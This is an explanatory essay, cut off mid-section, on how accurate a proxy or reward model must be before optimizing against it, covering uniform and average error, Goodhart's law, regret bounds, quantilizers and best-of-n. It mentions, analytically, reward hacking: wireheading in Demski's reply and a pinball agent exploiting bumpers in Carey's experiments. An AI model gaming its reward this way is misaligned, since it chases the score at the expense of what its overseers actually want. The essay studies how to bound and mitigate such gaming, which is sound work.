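# How accurate a model must be before it is safe to optimize against it

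## Models, optimizers and two measures of error

Model-based optimization means choosing a design, plan or policy by searching for the one that a model rates highest. Engineers use physical simulators for this, chemists use learned predictors of how a molecule will behave, and AI developers use reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. The model replaces a measurement that would be impractical to repeat for every candidate. But no model is exactly right, and a search can end on a candidate that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. How accurate a model must be to prevent this depends partly on the definition of accuracy.

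A baker wants a new loaf and is considering 1,000 recipes that differ in oven temperature, baking time and amount of water. Each recipe is an option, x. Its true value, f(x), is the average mark out of 100 that customers would give the loaf. Baking and tasting all 1,000 would take years, so the baker fits a formula to the marks of past loaves and uses it to estimate the mark of every recipe. That estimate is the model, f̂(x), read "f-hat". Depending on the field, people also call it a proxy, a surrogate, a simulator or a reward function.

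The optimizer is whatever process then looks for an option with a high f̂(x). Sorting the list and taking the top line is enough to count. So are evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions score well. If x* is the best option and x̂ the one that the optimizer picks, the loss is the regret:

regret = f(x*) − f(x̂)

Regret depends only on true values. A baker who expected a mark of 90 and got 80 has no regret in this sense if no recipe would have earned more than 80.

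*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual machine-learning version of the same problem, in which researchers fit a surrogate to the results of past experiments and then maximize the surrogate. This would be enough if the surrogate were accurate over the whole input space. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the options are the outputs of an AI model, f is the reward from an oracle that developers would use for all of the training if they could, and f̂ is the reward from a judge that stands in for the oracle.

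### Two ways to sum up the error

The error on a single option x is the absolute difference between f̂(x) and f(x). If f̂(x) is larger, the model overestimates that option. Two common measures combine the errors on many options into one number that describes the whole model.

The uniform error, ε, is the largest gap over all the options that the optimizer can choose:

ε = max |f̂(x) − f(x)|

The average error is the expected gap when x comes at random from a reference distribution, μ:

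average error = E |f̂(x) − f(x)|, with x drawn from μ

The reference distribution μ is often that of the training data. In the baker example, μ gives each of the 1,000 recipes the same probability.

A small uniform error guarantees a small average error, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, but the uniform error can be large even when the average error is small. Suppose the baker's formula is off by one point on 990 of 1,000 recipes. The other ten call for a very hot oven, which burns the crust before the inside has set. Customers would give those loaves 50, but the formula predicts 90 because hardly any loaf in the baker's data came from an oven that hot. The average error is (990 × 1 + 10 × 40) / 1,000 = 1.39 points, while the uniform error is 40.

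The average error also changes with μ, even for the same formula. If μ put half of its weight on the ten hot-oven recipes, the average error would be 20.5 points. A reported average error of a point or two therefore means little unless we know which distribution it was averaged over.

Ordinary training produces gaps of this kind. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a neural network on 1,000 samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), a fast ripple on top of a slow wave. The single input x ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so each ripple had more than 100 samples. The network was 22 layers deep and 50 units wide, and it trained for 5,000 passes through the data. Its average error (the L¹ error) was 0.0028, and its largest error (the L∞ error) was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. Berner and colleagues list 2²⁴ random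 points, about 16.8 million, in their settings for measuring the errors. The function's values run from about −1 to 2.1, so the network was off by roughly 0.1% of that range on average and 6% at the worst point.

An error of six percent is notable for a function of one variable with plentiful, noise-free data. In another run, Berner and colleagues trained one small network to imitate another from 100 samples, and the largest error was about eleven times the average. The plot showed that this happened because the network being copied had narrow spikes between the samples.

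Testing can easily miss a spike like that too. Training directly reduces the average error, and a random held-out sample estimates it well. The same sample gives only a lower limit for the maximum error, because the worst point may lie between the test points. Berner and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing a small uniform error can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their network used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) later showed that, with more data, a ReLU network's root-mean-square error, which is an average measure, can fall at the best possible rate while its maximum error still falls very slowly. The maximum error can fall faster in networks with smooth units.

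### Random arrival and search

Whether the gap between the two measures does harm depends on how the options are chosen. If the baker pulls one recipe a day out of a hat and uses the formula only to forecast the mark, the forecast is off by a single point on 99 days out of 100. A small average error always gives some protection when options are drawn at random, because large errors must be rare. The share of options with an error above t is at most the average error divided by t. For the network of Berner and colleagues, an error above 0.1 can occur on at most 2.8% of inputs, so someone who feeds it random inputs will seldom notice a problem.

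Suppose the baker draws n recipes at random and bakes the one with the highest predicted mark. Suppose also that the best possible recipe would earn a true mark of 80. The formula predicts at most 81 for any recipe outside the hot-oven group, so the baker picks a hot-oven recipe, with its predicted 90, whenever the draw includes one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one recipe, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. A baker who draws enough recipes will almost certainly choose one that is predicted to earn 90 but truly earns 50, for a regret of 30 points relative to the best recipe. The formula's average error is 1.39 points however many recipes the baker draws.

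The direction of the error also matters. If the formula had given the hot-oven loaves 10 where customers would give 50, the average error would still be 1.39 and the uniform error still 40. But the optimizer would pass over those recipes and choose one whose predicted mark is off by a point, and the regret could not exceed 2. A search for high scores favors overestimated options. Passing over an underestimated option does no harm unless it is the best one.

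In the example with the hat, every recipe came from μ, but many optimizers propose candidates that do not. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and Yuan, 2025), a review of methods that work from a fixed set of past data, describes searches that end in regions the data never covered, where the model's mistakes produce misleadingly high estimates. Planning has a similar problem. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that predict the consequences of actions. A planner tries many sequences of actions inside such a network and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost, and some of those sequences lead to states unlike any in the training data. The paper includes a proof that a network can have zero error on the data and an arbitrarily large error on the states the planner considers. In the paper's experiments,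 networks trained from different random starting points varied by fourteen percentage points in how often the planner reached its goal, and the usual one-step prediction error on held-out data was essentially uncorrelated with that success rate.

Berner and colleagues name face recognition for access control among the uses for which average accuracy is not enough. Like an optimizer, an intruder can search, trying inputs until one fools the system, however rare such inputs are.

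More search does not always make the outcome worse, though. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) tests this on genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that engineers assemble so that a cell computes a logical function. A simple simulator ranked the designs, and two more detailed simulators scored the same picks from the same proposals. One estimated how far a circuit slows the cell's growth, which the simple simulator does not represent at all. By that measure, normalized regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search grew more intense. The other measured how clearly the circuit's "on" state differs from its "off" state. By that measure, the simple simulator's top design was also the best one, and regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199. More intense search brought the choice closer to the simple simulator's top design, so its effect on regret depended on how good that design was. The comparison is convincing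 as a test of search because only the scoring measure changed. However, Flynn's "true" values are themselves calculated from laboratory measurements of single gates, so they are weak evidence about living cells.

### Goodhart's law

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". In the baker's problem, f̂ tracks f well enough until someone starts choosing options for their high f̂.

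Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind the law in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each a simple formal model. Garrabrant's examples mostly use height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for noise in the score, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
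- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the score in a way that does not raise the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players tend to be tall and start practicing. Here skill is the proxy and height the goal, and practice improves only the skill.
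- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own manipulate the score, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

The hot-oven loaves are mainly a case of the extremal kind. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) singles out this kind as hard to anticipate, because a proxy may show no sign of failure under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization. The baker who compares ten recipes at a time would usually see nothing wrong with the formula.

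### How accurate, and where

In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask where a learned model must be accurate for optimization to succeed. Researchers have given four main answers to the combined question of where the model must be accurate and how accurate it must be there.

The strictest requirement is that the model be accurate everywhere. If its error is at most ε on every option (a uniform bound), the regret is at most 2ε, however hard the optimizer searches. For the network of Berner and colleagues, that would allow a regret of up to 0.38. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* derives this result. In a comment on that post, Abram Demski objected that uniform bounds seem very unrealistic in many cases, since the proxy may be completely wrong about a few options. Demski thought it more realistic to assume a small average error on the plans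 that people might think up.

A second answer, which builds on that assumption, is that average accuracy is enough if something limits the optimizer. For example, a rule could require it to draw at random from the top one percent of the reference distribution instead of taking the option with the highest score.

Others hold that the model needs to be accurate only at certain points, such as the option the optimizer chooses and the best option available. Qian and colleagues prove that, for several standard algorithms, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path of the search.

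The last answer depends on how the errors are distributed. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas (2023) treats the score as the true value plus an independent error. He concludes that one can optimize at full strength if extreme errors are rare enough, but should optimize less strongly if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more frequent than under a normal distribution.

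## First view: the model must be accurate everywhere

The proof that a uniform error of ε limits regret to 2ε does not depend on how the optimizer searches. The limit is the same whether the optimizer compares ten recipes or ten billion, follows gradients or guesses, and it holds even where nobody has collected data. Someone whose model really has a small ε can therefore add computing power without checking the model again, which none of the weaker requirements allows.

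### The proof

Let x* be the best option and x̂ the option with the highest rating. Adding and subtracting the model's rating of each splits the regret into three gaps:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

- f(x*) − f̂(x*) is how far the model underestimates the best option. It is at most ε.
- f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂) is how far the rating of the best option exceeds the rating of the chosen one. It is at most zero, because x̂ has the highest rating of all.
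- f̂(x̂) − f(x̂) is how far the model overestimates the chosen option. It is at most ε.

The sum is therefore at most 2ε. If the baker's formula were within one point on all 1,000 recipes, including the hot-oven loaves, no search could lose more than two points. But ε for the actual formula was 40, so the limit was 80 points on a 100-point scale, which is nearly useless.

Uniform accuracy also makes the chosen option's predicted value trustworthy, because the option's true value is at least f̂(x̂) − ε. A baker with ε = 1 who sees a forecast of 80 can count on at least 79.

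The factor of two is necessary. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 1 − 2ε, and the model rates both at 1 − ε. The model is off by exactly ε on each, but an optimizer that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the options are worth 1 and 0.9, and the model rates both at 0.95. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to show that the bound must include both the error at the best option and the error at the chosen one.

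Many optimizers stop before they reach the top. If the rating of the chosen option is within δ of the highest rating, the gap between the two ratings is at most δ instead of zero:

regret ≤ 2ε + δ

Zhu and colleagues prove this for agents that plan with a world model, which is a learned predictor of what each action would lead to. They also show why δ cannot be ignored. Suppose three actions, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0, 0 and c. The model is right about B and C but rates A at a tiny ε instead of 0. The agent follows an odd rule: it takes B if the rating of A is positive, and C otherwise. The tiny error makes the agent take B instead of C and lose c in reward. The bound still holds because the agent chose an action that the model rated c below the best one, which makes δ equal to c. The guarantee is therefore useful only for optimizers that come close to maximizing the model's ratings.

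### Slightly wrong rewards

The 2018 forum post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* applies the same argument to reward functions. It uses a Markov decision process, in which an agent at each step is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with a certain probability. The options are now policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and the value of a policy is the average reward over the states it visits.

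Write R* for the true reward function and R̂ for the estimate. Let π* be the best policy under R* and π̂ the policy that someone obtained by optimizing R̂. The post sets out three conditions:

1. The best policy, π*, earns at most ε less under the estimate R̂ than under the true reward R*.
2. Under R̂, the chosen policy π̂ earns at most ε less than π* does.
3. The chosen policy earns at most ε less under R* than under R̂.

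The regret is the sum of the three shortfalls, so it is at most 3ε. If R̂ is within ε of R* for every state and action, and π̂ is exactly optimal for R̂, then the shortfall in condition 2 is at most zero and the regret is below 2ε. Conditions 1 and 3 limit the error in only one direction, so they are weaker than uniform accuracy.

In one of the post's two examples, the states are the points of a line, and the true reward is 1 at s = 1 and 0 everywhere else. The estimate puts the reward of 1 at s = 0.999 instead, so a policy that is optimal for the estimate goes to 0.999, stays there and earns nothing. The reward is misplaced by only a thousandth, but uniform error compares values state by state, and at s = 1 the estimate is 0 while the true reward is 1. So ε is 1, and the bound correctly gives no protection. A tolerance in position, such as a peak located to within a millimeter, is therefore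 not a uniform bound on value, because a small shift in a narrow peak can cause a large error in value.

The other estimate gives 0.999 at s = 1, 0.001 at s = 0.999 and −10 at s = 2. The value at s = 1 is slightly wrong but still the highest, so the optimal policy correctly goes there and has no regret. The post presents this as a case where the regret bounds apply, which is true of the one-sided conditions but not of the uniform result. The −10 at s = 2 makes the uniform error 10, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of 20 when the largest possible regret is 1. Without that term, ε would be 0.001 and the bound would limit regret to 0.002. Requiring uniform accuracy can therefore be wasteful, because grossly underestimating a worthless state does no damage.

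### Errors that accumulate over time

The post averages rewards over steps, so an error of ε at each step remains an error of ε. Reinforcement learning more often adds rewards up, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones: a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its size. A reward error of ε per step can then change the value of a policy by as much as

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

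This is the reward term in a lemma of *On Training in Imagination* (2026). In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) split the loss of a whole policy in the same way as the regret above and find that it is at most twice the value error. For errors in reward, this bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 at that γ, so the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of the maximum.

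Errors about where actions lead are more serious. David Manheim pointed out in a reply that the 2ε result in the post assumes the model of the system is correct. If the model slightly misjudges the chance of moving from one state to another, its simulated agent will sometimes be in a different state from the real one, and every later prediction will be about the wrong situation.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the standard result about such errors, the simulation lemma. Take a process with N states, and let T be the number of steps that matter before discounting makes the rest negligible. If every reward and every transition probability in the model is within α of the truth, the model's value for any policy is within ε of the true value, provided that α is at most of the order of

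(ε / (N · T · G))²

where G is the largest total reward available in T steps. For 100 states, ten steps, a largest total of 10 and a tolerance of 1, this is about one part in a hundred million, up to a constant factor.

The form now in use has explicit constants. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ε_R be the largest error in a reward, and let ε_T be the largest error in the distribution of next states, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. Then for every state and policy, as Lobel and Parr give it,

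|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The squared denominator makes the value error much more sensitive to ε_T than to ε_R. At γ = 0.99, an ε_R of 0.02 allows a value error of 2 out of a possible 100, while an ε_T of 0.02 allows an error of 99. An ε_T of 0.02 means the model misplaces only one percent of the probability at each step.

Lobel and Parr found that the figure of 99 is too pessimistic by about a factor of two. The usual proof charges for a fresh one percent of misplaced probability at every step, and after a hundred steps it has charged for more probability than there is. By tracking how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, they obtained a bound that no one can improve:

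|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With the same numbers, this gives 49.75. A two-state process reaches this bound exactly. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 100. In the model, it has a one percent chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward, which lowers the total to 50.25. So even the best possible version of the lemma allows a one percent error per step to remove about half the predicted value. Doubling the bound limits a planner's regret to 99.5 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

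For tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards up to 1, Zhu and colleagues give the corresponding limit on the value error as

H·ε_r + (H(H − 1)/2)·ε_p

where ε_r is the reward error and ε_p is the share of probability that the model misplaces. Over ten steps the transition error counts 45 times, and over a hundred steps 4,950 times. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this quadratic growth is why some researchers simulate only short stretches with a learned model, say fewer than ten steps. Shortening the horizon is often easier than making the model a hundred times more accurate.

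The division into stages can itself be a choice. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write many candidate programs for a machine-learning task and must decide which are worth running, since a run can take hours. An agent can predict a program's run stage by stage and then score the predicted result. Its regret is then at most 2(H·ε_sim + ε_eval), where H is the number of stages, ε_sim is the error per stage and ε_eval is the scoring error. Or it can predict the final score directly, and its regret is then at most twice the error of that prediction. Direct prediction avoids the factor H, but the theorem does not bound the error of the single prediction, and a final score may be harder to predict than any one stage.

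Sequential tasks also give a reason to require accuracy everywhere. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020) proves that a simulator can be useless even if it differs from reality in only one combination of state and action, as long as nobody knows which one. In the worst case, the number of real trials an agent needs still grows with the total number of states. The paper goes on to give conditions that exclude such cases, but the proof shows that allowing a few errors in unknown places is a significant relaxation of the requirement.

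### Options closer together than 2ε

The guarantee limits how much value the optimizer can lose, but the model can still rank two options in either order if their values differ by less than 2ε. Lee and colleagues note that if the best option beats every other by more than 2ε, the optimizer will find it and lose nothing.

This matters most late in a project, when the remaining improvements are small. Suppose the baker already sells a loaf that earns 79, the best possible loaf would earn 80, and the formula is within one point everywhere. The formula may then recommend a loaf that earns 78. The regret of 2 is within the bound, but the baker earns 1 less than before. To be sure of an improvement over a known option, the predicted advantage has to exceed the possible errors on both options combined.

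Zhu and colleagues turn this into a rule for agents. The agent follows the world model only when the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error, and otherwise gathers more evidence about the model. On three tests of tool use, an agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63% of the time without a world model, 51% when it always used one, and 92% with the rule. The drop to 51% came entirely from one test, where success fell from 69% to 22.5%, while the world model helped a little on the other two. These error bounds are weaker than a uniform ε, because the method calibrates them on past requests and they can fail with a small probability. The results support comparing the predicted gain with the likely error, but they don't test the 2ε theorem.

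In tasks with many steps, a model's accuracy also makes it hard to judge whether a ranking is safe. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small uniform error in the transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions if their values are close enough. A model can also be completely wrong about the next state and still give every policy its exact value, for example when the predicted and real states have the same value.

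### Finding the model's maximum

The bound assumes that the optimizer can find an option near the top of the model's ratings. With a list of 1,000 recipes, it can check them all. With thousands of continuous settings, it cannot try everything and relies on the function's shape to guide it. Concave functions, which have a single hill, are the classic easy case for maximization, as convex functions are for minimization. An error of ε at every point can destroy that shape while leaving the values almost unchanged. Even a shallow ripple can trap a method that always moves uphill at a point arbitrarily far from the top.

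More cunning methods cannot always escape either. Singer and Vondrák (2015), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles*, prove this with a very simple function. Imagine a machine with a million dials, each of which turns from 0 to 1. Half of the dials help and half do harm, and nobody knows which are which. The true value is

f(x) = 1/2 + (sum of the helpful dials − sum of the harmful dials) / 1,000,000

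The best setting turns every helpful dial to 1 and every harmful dial to 0, for a value of 1. With exact values, a search can find it by turning up one dial at a time and checking whether the value rises. But suppose the model returns exactly 1/2 whenever the two sums differ by 25,000 or less, and the true value otherwise. Its error is never more than 0.025. Turning up a single dial changes the true value by a millionth, but within that range the model still returns 1/2. Any setting chosen without knowledge of the two groups nearly balances them, and by the formula in the proof, the chance that one query makes the sums differ by more than 25,000 is below 10⁻⁴⁴. A search could therefore make a trillion queries and get 1/2 every time, which gives no information about which dials are helpful.

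Finding the model's true maximum would give a regret of at most 0.05, but the search ends with a setting worth at most 0.525, so its regret is at least 0.475. In general, Singer and Vondrák show that with n dials and an error slightly larger than 1/√n, the number of queries needed to do much better than this grows faster than any polynomial in n.

A smaller error restores the shape. Belloni, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing*, consider functions that differ from a convex one by at most t/n, where t is the accuracy that the user wants. Their method takes random steps, at first almost regardless of value and then with a growing bias toward good values. It gets within t of the optimum after roughly n^4.5 evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Risteski (2016), in *Algorithms and matching lower bounds for approximately-convex optimization*,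 then located the boundary between searchable and unsearchable problems. For functions with slopes of at most 1, on a well-rounded region of diameter 1, the tolerable error is about

max { t²/√n, t/n }

again up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 dials and a target of t = 0.1, that is 0.0001. The 2ε bound alone would suggest that an error of 0.05 is good enough, so the need to search makes the requirement some 500 times stricter. Smoother functions tolerate somewhat more. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky, Pavlov and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, put the limit for them at about t^1.5/√n over much of the range. The problem is not confined to convex functions: *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites several proofs that small uniform errors in linear models can make a near-optimal action difficult to identify.

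These results limit what an optimizer can achieve, but they do not make it less safe. A failed search makes δ in the bound large but leaves ε unchanged. The machine in the example ends up with a mediocre setting, and the model's predicted value for that setting is also mediocre. The proofs assume that the optimizer has access only to the values the model returns. An optimizer with access to the model's formula may do better, since the formula specifies the two groups of dials. If the model is concave, ordinary methods find its maximum and the full 2ε guarantee applies. This is a good reason to fit models that are easy to search, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

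### How to obtain a uniform bound

Bounding a model's error everywhere requires some knowledge of the function between the measured points. Numerical analysts usually get this from a limit on how sharply the function can bend. If its second derivative is never larger than M, and straight lines join exact samples at a spacing of h, the error between samples is at most Mh²/8. For the rippled function on which Berner and colleagues trained their network, M is at most 2,525, so with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the straight lines are guaranteed to be within about 0.0003 of the function everywhere. The network, trained on the same number of samples, was off by 0.19 at its worst point, about 600 times as much. The guarantee for the straight lines depends on M, which was worked out from the function's formula, and for most things people want to model, no formula is available. The number of samples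 needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At 1,000 points per input, three inputs require a billion samples.

A model with finitely many states and actions can be tested on every combination of the two. Kearns and Singh calculate how many visits a state needs before its estimates are accurate enough for the simulation lemma, and the number grows with the fourth power of N·T·G/ε. By a formula from Zhu and colleagues, a model with 100 states and ten actions needs about 400,000 samples of each combination, or 400 million in all, to limit the misplaced probability to one percent everywhere with 95% confidence. At γ = 0.99, an error of one percent could still halve the predicted value.

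Repeating a measurement helps if the errors are random. Belloni and colleagues point out that the average of enough noisy evaluations is, with high probability, within a fixed distance of the truth. Repetition does not help with rounding, an equation solver that stops early or a flaw in a simulation, because, as Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues explain, these errors are the same each time. Engineers control rounding by carrying more digits, and early stopping by running the solver until the remaining error is below a set tolerance. But this limits only the distance between the computed answer and the exact solution of the equations. If the baker's equations leave out the burning of the crust, solving them to twelve digits will not improve the forecast for a hot oven.

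For learned models, developers rarely have a uniform bound. Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic to pick the better of two programs, and it was right on 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs. This average doesn't limit how bad its worst mistake could be. Still, three program-writing agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster when they used ForeCritic in place of most of their test runs or in place of a weaker judge. Their average scores were higher or at most 0.01 lower.

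## Second view: average accuracy is enough if the optimizer is limited

In his reply to *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Abram Demski objected to uniform bounds using the example of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success. The proxy is then high whatever the true value is. Few of the plans that people think up involve tampering with the signal, so the proxy's average error over those plans can still be low. Demski pointed out that a low average error does not protect a maximizer, which may well choose one of the few plans where the error is large, but he believed that quantilizers would do better. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution μ, as ranked by the model.

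### A million designs

Suppose an engineer has a catalogue of a million designs, all equally likely under μ. The true values of 999,999 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is exactly right about each. The remaining design has a hidden fault that makes it worth −999, but the model rates it 1, the highest rating in the catalogue. The average error is 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001, and the uniform error is 1,000.

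A maximizer picks the faulty design and loses about 1,000. A 1% quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 highest-rated designs, which include the faulty one. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the faulty design, so its expected loss from the fault is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1. This equals the average error divided by q, or 0.001 / 0.01.

Ratings in the top 1% average 0.995, so the quantilizer also loses about 0.005 in value by not simply taking the highest-rated design. Its expected true value is therefore about 0.895, compared with 0.5 for a design drawn at random and −999 for the maximizer's choice. These are averages, and an engineer who draws the faulty design still loses the full 1,000.

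### The density-ratio bound

The same reasoning works for any choice rule π that gives each option x a probability π(x). The density ratio π(x)/μ(x) is how many times likelier the option is under the choice rule than under the reference distribution. If D is the largest density ratio, then

E_π |f̂ − f| = Σ μ(x) · [π(x)/μ(x)] · |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ D × average error

A quantilizer gives each option in the top fraction q a probability of at most μ(x)/q and every other option zero, so D is at most 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves this as a lemma. A maximizer that always picks the same design out of a million has D = 1,000,000. The bound on its loss is 1,000, which equals its actual loss.

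The 2ε argument now carries over. Let π* be the rule with the highest expected true value among all rules whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q. The regret of the quantilizer against π* again splits into three gaps:

- The model underestimates π* by at most (average error)/q.
- The expected rating of π* exceeds that of the quantilizer by at most zero. With a cap on every probability, the way to get the highest expected rating is to fill the top options up to the cap, and that is what a quantilizer does.
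- The model overestimates the quantilizer's choice by at most (average error)/q.

So the regret against the best rule under the same limit is at most

2 × (average error) / q

The factor of two is unnecessary. Both rules give each option a probability between 0 and μ(x)/q, so the two probabilities differ by at most μ(x)/q. Only this difference affects the regret, so the bound falls to (average error)/q. In the catalogue, the regret equals this bound, since the best limited rule would gain 0.1 by replacing the faulty design with the next one in line.

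This guarantee is weaker than 2ε because it holds only on average, and only relative to other rules under the same limit. Even if one design in the catalogue were worth 1,000 and the model predicted this correctly, a 1% quantilizer would pick it only once in 10,000 draws.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, examines what guarantees remain when a reward model that fits its data well is optimized against. The density ratio gives a partial answer. If the ratio is at most D, the error measured on μ can grow by at most a factor of D, so a developer who controls D can use ordinary test results to bound the error under optimization.

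### Hidden costs

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers. Her theorem limits the expected size of a cost that the model leaves out, such as the damage from a crash caused by a system told to make money on the stock market. The cost can be unknown, as long as it is never negative. The expected cost of a 10% quantilizer is at most ten times that of drawing from μ, and for a 1% quantilizer it is at most a hundred times.

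Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee. Carey's version of the theorem shows why. If a rule makes some action 1,000 times more likely than μ does, and only that action has a cost, the rule multiplies the expected cost by 1,000. In a continuous space, where each single action has probability zero under μ, a rule that always takes one action has no guarantee, even if it picks the action by a weighted sum of the model's rating and the action's similarity to human behavior.

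The guarantee becomes less useful if the model can also miss benefits. Carey assumes only that the hidden effects average at least −k under μ, so benefits can cancel costs. Suppose the engineer's catalogue also contains a low-rated design worth 1,000 more than its rating. The hidden effects now average zero, but the 1% quantilizer still has an expected loss of 0.1, because the underrated design is not in its top 1%. If both errors were a million times larger, the average would still be zero, but the expected loss would be 100,000. Carey proves that under this assumption only plain imitation (drawing from μ itself) keeps any guarantee.

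The density-ratio bound avoids the problem because it uses absolute errors, which cannot cancel. But this means a test for bias is not enough, because a model's errors can average to zero over μ even when its average absolute error is large.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a pinball program earned points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true objective penalized. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top fraction q of human demonstrations. They beat agents trained to maximize the misleading reward on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The test was small, with between 4 and 38 recordings in the top 1% of demonstrations.

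### Sampling instead of training

Someone who can sample from μ can get a 1% quantilizer without training one, by drawing 1,000 options, ranking them and choosing at random among the top ten. No option is then more than 100 times likelier than under μ, so the bound for q = 1% holds exactly. Building the limit into an agent's weights is harder. One author in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, wrote that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

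Best-of-n sampling is a simpler procedure that draws n options and takes the one with the highest rating. AI developers use it to choose among n answers from a language model, with a reward model providing the ratings. An option can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its density ratio is at most n. In the catalogue, the best of 100 has an expected loss of 0.1 from the fault, the same as the 1% quantilizer.

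### Chi-squared limits and squared error

The largest density ratio is a strict thing to limit, because a single option can determine it. A softer choice is the average density ratio under the rule itself:

C = E_π [π(x)/μ(x)]

The chi-squared divergence between π and μ is C − 1, although some authors halve it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, so

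E_π |f̂ − f| ≤ √C × root-mean-square error

A quantilizer has C = 1/q. For best-of-n, Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so C is roughly n/2 for large n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this dependence on C is unavoidable. Their result covers any method that can sample from μ and look up each sample's probability and rating. For every C from 16 up to the largest value μ allows, there are cases where the method's regret against a rule with that C is at least ¼√C · e, where e is the root-mean-square error.

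They also bound the regret of best-of-n. Up to constants, it is at most

R · C · log(R/e) / n + √n · e

where R is the largest possible reward and C belongs to the rule used for comparison. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are likelier to include a good answer. The second grows because more draws are also likelier to include an overrated one. Even with the best n, the regret can be of order e^(2/3) instead of e. If e is 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring the other factors. Best-of-n has only one setting, which controls both how much the method searches and how far it departs from μ.

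Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (f̂(x) − λ) / β)

so that the weight is zero below a threshold λ and rises in a straight line above it. The setting β controls caution: a larger β lowers the threshold and spreads the choice over more answers. The method first draws n answers and finds the λ at which the weights average 1. It then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. For large n, this maximizes the expected rating minus β times the chi-squared divergence. More samples only improve the approximation, so the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. With the best β, the regret is at most a constant times √C · e, which matches the lower limit. In tests on school mathematics problems, its accuracy did not fall with more samples as that of best-of-n did. The best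 β depends on C and e, though, and developers may know neither.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also adds pessimism to best-of-n. Its theory assumes that the reward model's errors come only from unfamiliar features. If so, we can't tell from a small error on μ how wrong the model is on unfamiliar answers, so the method has to penalize unfamiliarity itself.

### KL limits and exponential error

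Developers who train language models against a reward model more often limit the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio:

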